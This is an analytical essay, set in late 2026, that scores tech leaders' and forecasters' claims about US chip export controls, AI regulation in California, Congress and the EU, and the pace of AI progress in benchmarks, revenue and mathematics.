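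Public complaints about chip shortages are some evidence that the export controls are holding Chinese AI back, but they can't settle the question. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the controls are holding it back. The reader expects such complaints with 80% probability if they are, and with 30% probability if they aren't, since AI companies everywhere want more chips. After hearing the complaints, the reader should raise the 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. These numbers are invented, but complaints of this kind should shift a reader's view by about that much.

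A lack of money could also explain the second case. Rhodium Group expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and their AI labs' revenue covers less than 8% of it. Logan Wright, who co-wrote that research, thinks financing will probably be "more decisive" than chips in the long run, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). If a lack of cash is holding Tencent and Alibaba back, they would also delay models and grow more slowly, and selling them more chips wouldn't help much. A scorer can check whether the companies are paying high prices to rent chips, as they would if they were short of chips, or cutting their orders, as they would if they were short of money.

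The November rule on remote access is the best test so far. Anthropic named overseas data centres as one of the main ways Chinese companies stay close to American ones. If Washington enforces the rule through 2027 and approves no stronger chips, the gap should widen well beyond eight months. If the gap stays the same, Amodei's side will need an explanation other than that loophole.

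## Did AI regulation do what leaders said it would?

Nobody can fairly score tech leaders' best-known claims about AI law. Most have no date or contain a word like "could" or "risk", and the loudest were about a California bill that the governor vetoed. Since then, no leading AI developer appears to have left California or the European Union because of an AI law, but some companies have kept products out of Europe.

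The claims include a request for a new law, conditional forecasts of what a law would do, and a threat to leave.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Obstacle to scoring | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Congress should create an agency to license the most powerful AI | A request, with no date | No such agency by December 2026 |
| May 2023 | Altman | OpenAI will "cease operating" in the EU if it can't comply with the AI Act | A threat whose condition never arose | OpenAI stayed |
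| Aug 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, investors | The number of models that California's SB 1047 covers will probably triple within the year | Wrong starting count | Veto |
| Aug 2024 | OpenAI | SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California | Veto | Record investment in California |
| Aug 2024 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, and Daniel Ek, Spotify | Europe risks missing the next wave of AI investment | "Risks", and no date | Europe is far behind, for several possible reasons |
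| Dec 2025 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | State-by-state rules would bring the AI industry to a halt | No date | No halt so far |

### Calls for a licensing agency

*OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government needed an agency to license the most powerful AI systems, with the authority to "take that license away". Such ideas were popular that year, when governments held their first AI safety summit and the EU rewrote its draft AI Act to cover systems like ChatGPT. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the politics then turned, until the federal government was actively opposing state attempts to regulate the most advanced models.

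Altman didn't say that Congress would act, and three and a half years after his testimony the United States still has no comprehensive AI law. Congress has passed narrower measures. Steptoe (2025), a law firm's list of federal AI bills, showed one enacted by December 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the person's consent. That month Congress also passed a defence law with provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press. Otherwise the Trump administration has relied mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders, according to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026).

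Something like licensing has arrived without a law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills before Congress in December 2026. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A 2023 forecast that the government would end up vetting the most powerful models would therefore look fairly good, though a forecast that Congress would pass a licensing law would have been wrong.

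All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a company's models improve. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if that happened in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028, more than five years after Altman's testimony. A separate bill from September would ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

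### Would federal law override the states?

Companies that opposed state AI laws usually asked for a single national law instead. So far Congress has moved away from giving them one that overrides the states:

- In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The override covered only laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.
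- In December 2026 none of the three main bills, including Trahan's own FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

The companies could still get what they wanted. A Senate draft from September would override state AI laws (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October some Democrats feared that Republicans would push a bill of their choosing through Congress before the newly elected members took their seats (Hashim and Irwin (2026), *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

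Progress in AI helped change the politics. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI dates the shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, he writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the White House had mostly dismissed the security risks and tried to block state safety laws. Forecasting legislation therefore depends partly on forecasting technology, and few people in 2025 expected models to become so good at hacking within a year.

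Huang made the strongest claim about state laws. In December 2025, a month after complaining that the states might produce 50 sets of rules, he told reporters in Washington that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. California's main AI safety law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, still released GPT-6 Astra eight months later. Huang could argue that one state's law doesn't yet test his forecast. But New York modelled its RAISE Act on the California law, so the states' rules conflict less than he implied.

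### The exodus from California

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic risks before release and be able to shut them down. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones.

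Many investors and companies forecast that the bill would do serious damage. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener in a letter that it would slow innovation and lead California's engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. NVCA (2024), the venture capital industry's association, wrote that the bill's provisions would "inevitably stifle" innovation. The start-up investor Y Combinator saw "a massive incentive" to move AI work elsewhere. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) thought developers would probably choose to work outside California.

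These forecasts assumed that a company could escape the bill by moving. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) replied that the bill covered anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based, so a company would also have to give up its customers in the state. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) answered that the bill's text contained no condition about doing business in California, and that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders. If the firm was right about the courts, moving would have worked. No court considered the question, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

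The firm also forecast that the number of models the bill covered would probably "at least triple within the year". It started from a count of three existing models above a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, but that threshold was for adapting a model that the bill already covered. A new model had to pass 10²⁶, and Wiener had written a month earlier that no public model had done so, so the correct starting count was zero.

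The underlying worry was more reasonable. The firm cited an estimate that the computing used to train AI was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, training runs would grow from 4 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about eight months, so the bill would soon have covered new models. It would have covered start-ups only if they also spent $100 million on training. The firm said start-ups routinely did, but its evidence was that several had raised that much from investors, not that they had spent it on one model.

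On the day OpenAI sent its letter, Anthropic, also based in San Francisco, told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, said California should probably pass it. Anthropic and Musk also had commercial interests, but their disagreement with OpenAI is a reason to doubt that an exodus was obvious to people in the industry.

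### What the later laws can show

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, protects employees who report serious risks, and sets up a system for reporting critical safety incidents to the state, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). It is much milder than SB 1047, which would have required testing before release and made developers liable for some harms. Even if SB 53 does no damage, SB 1047 might have.

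It can test the warnings about SB 53 itself, though. Critics cautioned that this law too could push AI development out of California, according to StateScoop. The evidence is against them so far:

| Period | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Bay Area's share of the world's venture funding for AI start-ups | More than half |
| 2025 | Bay Area's share of the world's AI funding | About 60%, or $126 billion |
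| 2025, first nine months | Bay Area's share of American venture deals | 22%, the second-highest in a decade |
| 2026, to about August | Venture capital raised by Californian companies | About $366 billion, more than three times the other 49 states combined |

The 2026 figure, from Foley & Lardner's *California's $366 Billion Venture Capital Boom*, means that California received more than three-quarters of American venture capital in the first months after SB 53 took effect. Investors were backing a few giant AI companies and would probably have done so without the law, but the money makes a large exodus very hard to believe.

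These totals are much less informative about small companies, which the investors said they were most worried about, because rounds of $100 million or more made up 77% of AI funding in 2025, according to TechBriefly (2026). The number of deals is a better measure, and PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) shows that the Bay Area also did well by that measure. But its figures end before SB 53 took effect, so a fair test of the law's effect on start-ups needs the deal counts for 2026.

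Newsom (2024) said in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, a popular statistic that his office repeated a year later. If both used the same list, the number can't show whether any companies moved in between.

Andreessen Horowitz argued that California was losing companies, citing Tesla's move of its headquarters to Texas and a drop in technology jobs in San Francisco and San Jose between 2022 and 2023. The job losses came during an industry-wide slump, before the AI boom reached its height, so they did not establish a lasting trend.

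New York's RAISE Act can't settle anything yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027.

The forecasts about open models are also hard to test. The AI Alliance, an industry group, warned that SB 1047 would burden open-source developers and chill innovation. Y Combinator said that the bill's shutdown requirement "could function as a de facto ban" on open models, because a developer can't switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded. Wiener amended the bill to say that the requirement ended once a model left the developer's possession, but Andreessen Horowitz maintained that the new text didn't achieve this for original models. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, so the fact that American companies still release open models, as Amazon did this month, doesn't show whether the forecasts were right.

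### Is Europe falling behind?

In August 2024 Zuckerberg and Ek wrote in The Economist that Europe's complicated and inconsistent rules were holding developers back, and that Europeans risked missing the next wave of AI investment. Europe has received little of it. According to TechBriefly, American companies took 79% of the world's AI funding in 2025, leaving 21% for Europe, China and everyone else.

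The AI Act can't have started the gap between American and European AI. Stanford's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024 and three from Europe, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models like GPT didn't apply until August 2025. Zuckerberg and Ek could fairly reply that they were mainly complaining about older rules, especially on privacy, which had already delayed Meta's plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts. But Europe also has less venture capital and fewer large technology companies than the United States, and had both disadvantages long before it regulated AI.

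The evidence for tech leaders' forecasts about regulation is stronger on product availability. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-capable models in the EU, and its 2025 licence for Llama 4 still denied companies based there the right to use such models. Apple also held back its AI features, although the main ones reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after American users got them.

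In its letter, Andreessen Horowitz cited Meta and Apple as evidence that developers might cut California off. But Apple was objecting to the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and Meta's dispute was mostly with privacy regulators, so neither was reacting to safety rules like those in SB 1047. The EU's AI Act had been in force for one day when the firm sent the letter.

When Zuckerberg warned that Europeans would miss out on AI, Meta was already planning to withhold some of its AI from them. Because he decides what Meta releases, he was partly predicting his own decision.

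### Altman's threat to leave the EU

Eight days after asking the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman was in London criticising the EU's draft AI Act. The draft might have classed ChatGPT and GPT-4 as "high risk", which would have brought extra safety requirements. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," he said. He said OpenAI would try to comply but that there were technical limits.

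Malay Mail (2023) reported Altman's remark as a suggestion that the rules would force OpenAI out of Europe, leaving out the condition he had stated. It also reported that Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, had accused him of attempted "blackmail". On 26 May, two days after the remark, Altman tweeted that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave (SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says OpenAI has no plans to leave the EU* (2023)).

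OpenAI's threat in London to leave the EU was credible because the company had already blocked ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023, after the country's privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. But it made some changes and returned about four weeks later, and it later chose to comply and stay in the EU as well. It announced an office in Dublin in September 2023, and in 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign the code but also stayed.

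Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Large companies still have good reason to stay in the EU. One that earns 10% of its revenue there would lose more than three times the maximum fine in sales in the first year after leaving. Leaving makes sense only if compliance is impossible or very expensive, or if the company sells little in Europe.

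The rules that Altman objected to have not yet taken effect. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

### Warnings that change the law

Companies can reply that some of their warnings look wrong only because lawmakers listened and softened or dropped the law.

In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper arguing that its general-purpose systems should not count as high risk by default. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 dropped the wording that OpenAI opposed and gave such systems a shorter list of duties, according to documents obtained by TIME. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. OpenAI's private lobbying probably mattered more than Altman's public threat in London,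 which came eight months after the paper.

Warnings also changed SB 1047. Wiener says he included the $100 million condition to protect start-ups. In *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, Brice (2024) credits Andreessen Horowitz with a "winning crusade" against the bill. But Newsom didn't mention companies leaving when he explained the veto. He did worry about curbing innovation, but he also objected that the bill ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous, an objection investors were unlikely to raise.

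The governor then asked experts for advice, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 based on their recommendations. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and its co-founder Jack Clark praised the law for requiring transparency without prescriptive technical rules, according to The Hill. The critics of SB 1047 can claim some credit if SB 53 turns out to be harmless.

A simple count of failed warnings is misleading because it leaves out the bills that lawmakers dropped. Suppose companies warn about ten bills, four of which really would do serious harm. Lawmakers drop five, including three of the harmful ones. Only one of the five that pass does any harm, so a scorer who looked only at those would find that 20% of the warnings were right, when the true figure was 40%. Companies can mislead in the other direction by insisting that every bill they defeated would have been a disaster.

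The fairest test of such warnings is a law that passes largely unchanged despite them. Wiener points to California's privacy law, which opponents also said would drive companies away, yet the state's technology industry kept growing. However, he was defending his own bill and chose an example that supported his case. The EU's rules for high-risk AI would be a more demanding test, because companies have objected to them for years and the fines are large. But the EU has already postponed them once, partly because of those objections.

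## Do tech leaders forecast AI better than other people?

Since early 2025, the heads of AI companies have forecast the abilities of AI models better than superforecasters, the public and most AI researchers. The leaders usually expected advances too early, but the other groups expected them too late by a wider margin. The evidence is fairly thin, because nobody seems to have asked company leaders and everyone else the same questions at the same time. The leaders don't have this advantage in forecasts about cars or jobs.

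### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters, who have proven records in scored tournaments, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though "only a little". Reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have been about right, which is a lateness ratio of 1 to 3. Amodei's forecast about AI-written code fits this range if read as a forecast about Anthropic alone.

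Many of the outsiders' forecasts come from LEAP, a panel run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, so he was also grading himself.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems with checkable answers) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030; most others were lower | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
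| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above average | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The LEAP panel's forecasts of AI's 80% time horizon quickly went out of date. This measure is stricter than METR's usual one because a model must complete tasks of a given length four times out of five, instead of half the time. When a new LEAP survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model's horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI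 Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos.

People who work on these measurements also underestimated progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In early March, a new Anthropic model had a horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative. The uncertainty range for the 12-hour estimate was 5 to 66 hours, so the forecast could still prove accurate.

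Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had started improving faster in 2024, but he wasn't sure that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also added percentage points when he should have multiplied. For example, if a score has just risen from 2% to 4% in four months, adding two points every four months gives a forecast of 10% a year later, while doubling every four months gives 32%.

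Todd's ranking of the groups has some weaknesses. The superforecasters, experts and members of the public answered set questions with numbers, while the company leaders chose their own questions and wording, so "six to 18 months" is a rule of thumb rather than a score. Todd also picked the measures, and most of them are benchmarks or revenue, which have risen faster than almost anything else about AI. The results support his own argument, from March 2025, that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, although he reports his own misses in detail. Optimists will also beat cautious forecasters during any 18 months of unusually fast progress, whether or not they understand the technology better.

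In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR's horizons with data OpenAI and Google have published on how long a task their own staff can hand to AI. At 80% success, he reports, extrapolations of METR's horizon for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a model with an estimated horizon of eight hours would be reliable only on real tasks of about 15 minutes. Forecasts of slow progress were therefore more accurate for everyday work than for tests.

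### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has run a fairer comparison, though without company leaders. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months in 2022. Participants discussed the questions in teams, and the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Participants last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

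By the time of the first scoring, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
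| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but both groups scored very poorly. The experts' forecast of 8.6% has a Brier score of 0.84, and the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a score of 0.95. The expert figures also come from few people. Hadshar notes that as few as five AI specialists answered one of the tournament's long-range questions.

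Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The experts' advantage on AI disappeared because the tournament also covered green technology, which progressed more slowly than either group expected. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and climate experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

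AI and hydrogen specialists were each more optimistic about their own technology than the superforecasters were. That made the specialists more accurate about AI, which moved quickly, and less accurate about hydrogen, which didn't. Tech leaders may also tend to expect their own technology to arrive soon, which could explain why their forecasts look good for language models and very poor for self-driving cars.

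Two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend, did better than the individual participants. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suits both methods. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median did not beat the trend line. A company leader who says that AI will keep improving at its present rate may therefore forecast well without inside knowledge.

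LEAP has continued this work with a larger group, and the gap between superforecasters and experts may have closed. In the spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected a model to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037. Over nine months, superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by about twice as much as experts had. Both groups still expect AGI, on a demanding definition, around 2050, about two decades later than most company leaders do. It will be years before anyone can check which forecasts were more accurate.

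Question wording, the choice of participants and anchoring on numbers in the question can all distort the forecasts of panels like this, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). A critic of LEAP argued in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) that one question offered three scenarios for 2030, and that even the slowest described something close to AGI. Such a question could push answers towards faster progress, but the panel still underestimated progress, at least on benchmarks.

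### The AI Digest survey of 2025

At the start of 2025, AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments to the public, asked people to forecast AI progress that year. Most of the 421 participants found the survey through AI Digest's X posts and newsletter. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030. The respondents' views were close to those of AI company leaders, but unlike most of those leaders, they gave numerical forecasts.

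| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning engineering (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

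The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The respondents had an easier task than the people in the 2022 tournament, because they forecast one year ahead instead of three and knew the latest scores. The respondents did worse on biological and chemical risk. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of that danger from "medium" to "high" during the year, and it did.

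Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than the rest, though the difference could be chance. So believing that AGI is near doesn't seem to make people better at forecasting the next year of AI. The difference between this survey's results and the 2022 tournament's probably has more to do with the shorter horizon and the known starting scores.

An earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had a similar result. Its forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation.

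The boldest detailed forecast of this period came from outside the companies. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own research during 2027. Two of its authors, Eli Lifland and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, scored its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and raised this to about 75% in a July update. Todd gives a range of 70–90%. These paces correspond to lateness ratios of about 1.1 to 1.5, at the better end of Todd's range for company leaders. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading themselves, but they published the whole list, including a clear miss on SWE-bench Verified, where they expected 85% by mid-2025 and the best model scored 74.5%.

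### Revenue

Forecasters outside the companies were furthest off in estimating AI revenue. Most of these forecasts are for annualised revenue, which is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together at $16 billion by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027* | Leading company at $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
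| *AI 2027* | Largest company at $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together at $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Todd | Leading AI companies together at $225 billion by the end of 2026 | Still open, probably too high |

The AI Digest respondents' forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave them a starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on old data for OpenAI. The true figure was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure. Epoch AI calculates that revenue grew by a factor of 4.8.

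OpenAI overestimated its own revenue, whereas outsiders had underestimated the whole industry's. In October 2026 TechCrunch reported that the company's revenue was $20 billion below its earlier projection, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). An executive forecasting a company's revenue has to predict how much customers will spend on AI and how they will divide that money between the company and its rivals. One of OpenAI's rivals, Anthropic, was earning about 70% more in September 2026 than *AI 2027* had forecast for any company.

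### Mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest test of which groups forecast AI better, because many of them made dated forecasts about the same kind of event and a computer can check the answer. The best-known open questions are the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Only one had been solved when the current AI boom began.

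In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. The research group AI Impacts has run this series of surveys since 2016. The previous round had 2,778 participants, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so these are the largest samples of specialist opinion that exist. In July 2025, AI models solved five of the six Olympiad problems. Few mathematicians had expected that so soon, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), but Olympiad problems have known answers, and many mathematicians still doubted that AI would do much for research.

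The open problems began to fall in 2026:

- In mid-May OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry.
- On 19 July an Anthropic model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. Mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026).
- On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can "blow up" and give infinite speeds. They can. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million in computing and electricity, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).
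- On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day.

The researchers' median forecast was about 29 years, but the event took 21 months. The ratio of actual to predicted time was about 0.06.

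Someone could dispute whether the Navier–Stokes result counts, because OpenAI's proof lets a smooth outside force act on the fluid. Howlett (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". But in November, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster released a heavily AI-assisted proof that uses no outside force, and the Riemann hypothesis has no such loophole. The prizes are still unclaimed because the Clay Institute's rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and OpenAI has said it won't seek the money.

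Several forecasters gave probabilities that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, so their Brier scores are easy to calculate. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public about this in August and September 2025. On Metaculus, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by the users clearthis and Caracoa, had a deadline of July 2025, while isinlor (2020) asked whether AI would solve the next one to be solved. *2025 in AI predictions* records the forecast of Aidan McLau, an OpenAI researcher.

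| Forecaster | Forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| McLau, made in 2024 | 60% that an OpenAI model solves one in 2025 | Did not happen | 0.36 |
| Metaculus, 73 people | 1% before July 2025 | Did not happen | 0.0001 |
| LEAP experts, median | 10% by 2027, with AI solving it or giving substantial help | Happened | 0.81 |
| Todd | 7% by December 2027 | Happened | 0.86 |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | 38% that AI solves the next one | Happened | 0.38 |

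McLau's Brier score is poor, but his forecast was only about eight months too early. The median researcher's forecast was 28 years too late, and it has no Brier score because the survey result is a date, not a probability. Scoring a yes-or-no question with a single deadline doesn't show whether a forecaster was nearly right or far off, which is a good reason to ask for a range of dates.

The LEAP experts seem to have based their 10% on history. People had solved one Millennium problem in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution in the 28 months to the end of 2027 would be about 9%, with or without AI. Some of the panel's low forecasters made this argument explicitly. Others pointed to the prize's two-year wait, which made an award by 2027 almost impossible, so part of their doubt was about the prize rules, not AI.

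LEAP also asked panellists to explain their answers, and some discussed a forecast by Demis Hassabis. In January 2025 he said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and gave a timeframe of a year to a year and a half. Panellists with high forecasts often cited this as strong evidence, while those with low forecasts mostly left it out or dismissed it as a corporate pronouncement.

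The people who believed Hassabis were right that AI would find a solution, but his forecast about DeepMind missed. His deadline, about July 2026, passed without a solution, and a rival company found one two months later. As a forecast about AI, his prediction came true late, with a ratio of only 1.1. It concerned work already under way at his own company, where inside knowledge should help most.

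### Schmidt, Altman and OpenAI on discovery

Todd names Eric Schmidt as one of the few people who predicted AI's progress in mathematics. In 2025 (July, according to Todd), Schmidt said it was "likely" that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would emerge within one year. Todd notes that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Schmidt's forecast came true two months early if disproving an 80-year-old conjecture is enough to count as a world-class mathematician. If it takes something on the scale of Navier–Stokes, the forecast came true after 14 months instead of 12, a ratio of 1.2. Either way, he was far closer than the researchers. But a few months earlier he had also said that AI would replace most programmers within a year, which was badly wrong.

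Sam Altman's forecast was easier to meet. In June 2025 he wrote in a blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". This came true, but he deserves limited credit because the phrase is so vague that a minor result would have satisfied it. Still, by December AI had produced "novel insights" in every reasonable sense of the phrase.

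OpenAI's forecast was more cautious than his and turned out worse. The company said in 2025 that it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. The forecast didn't rule out significant discoveries before 2028, so it wasn't strictly wrong. But OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution less than a year later, so even with access to its own unreleased models, it had underestimated them.

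AI's success in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects. When OpenAI released a large batch of new mathematical results in October, it didn't explain the method or say how often the model had failed. Marcus (2026) argued in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system might be a step towards AGI or might work only where a computer can verify the answer. A leader's correct forecast about theorems is therefore little evidence about whether AI will soon cure diseases, where each test of an idea can take years.

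### Scoring the sceptics

Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster, is the most widely cited AI sceptic that Dan Luu had come across. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that it, Google and Microsoft were pushing AI because they had run out of ways to grow. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, compared this with the companies' accounts:

| Company | Revenue growth in 2025 | Revenue growth in the first half of 2026 |
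|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 15% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 17% | 18% |

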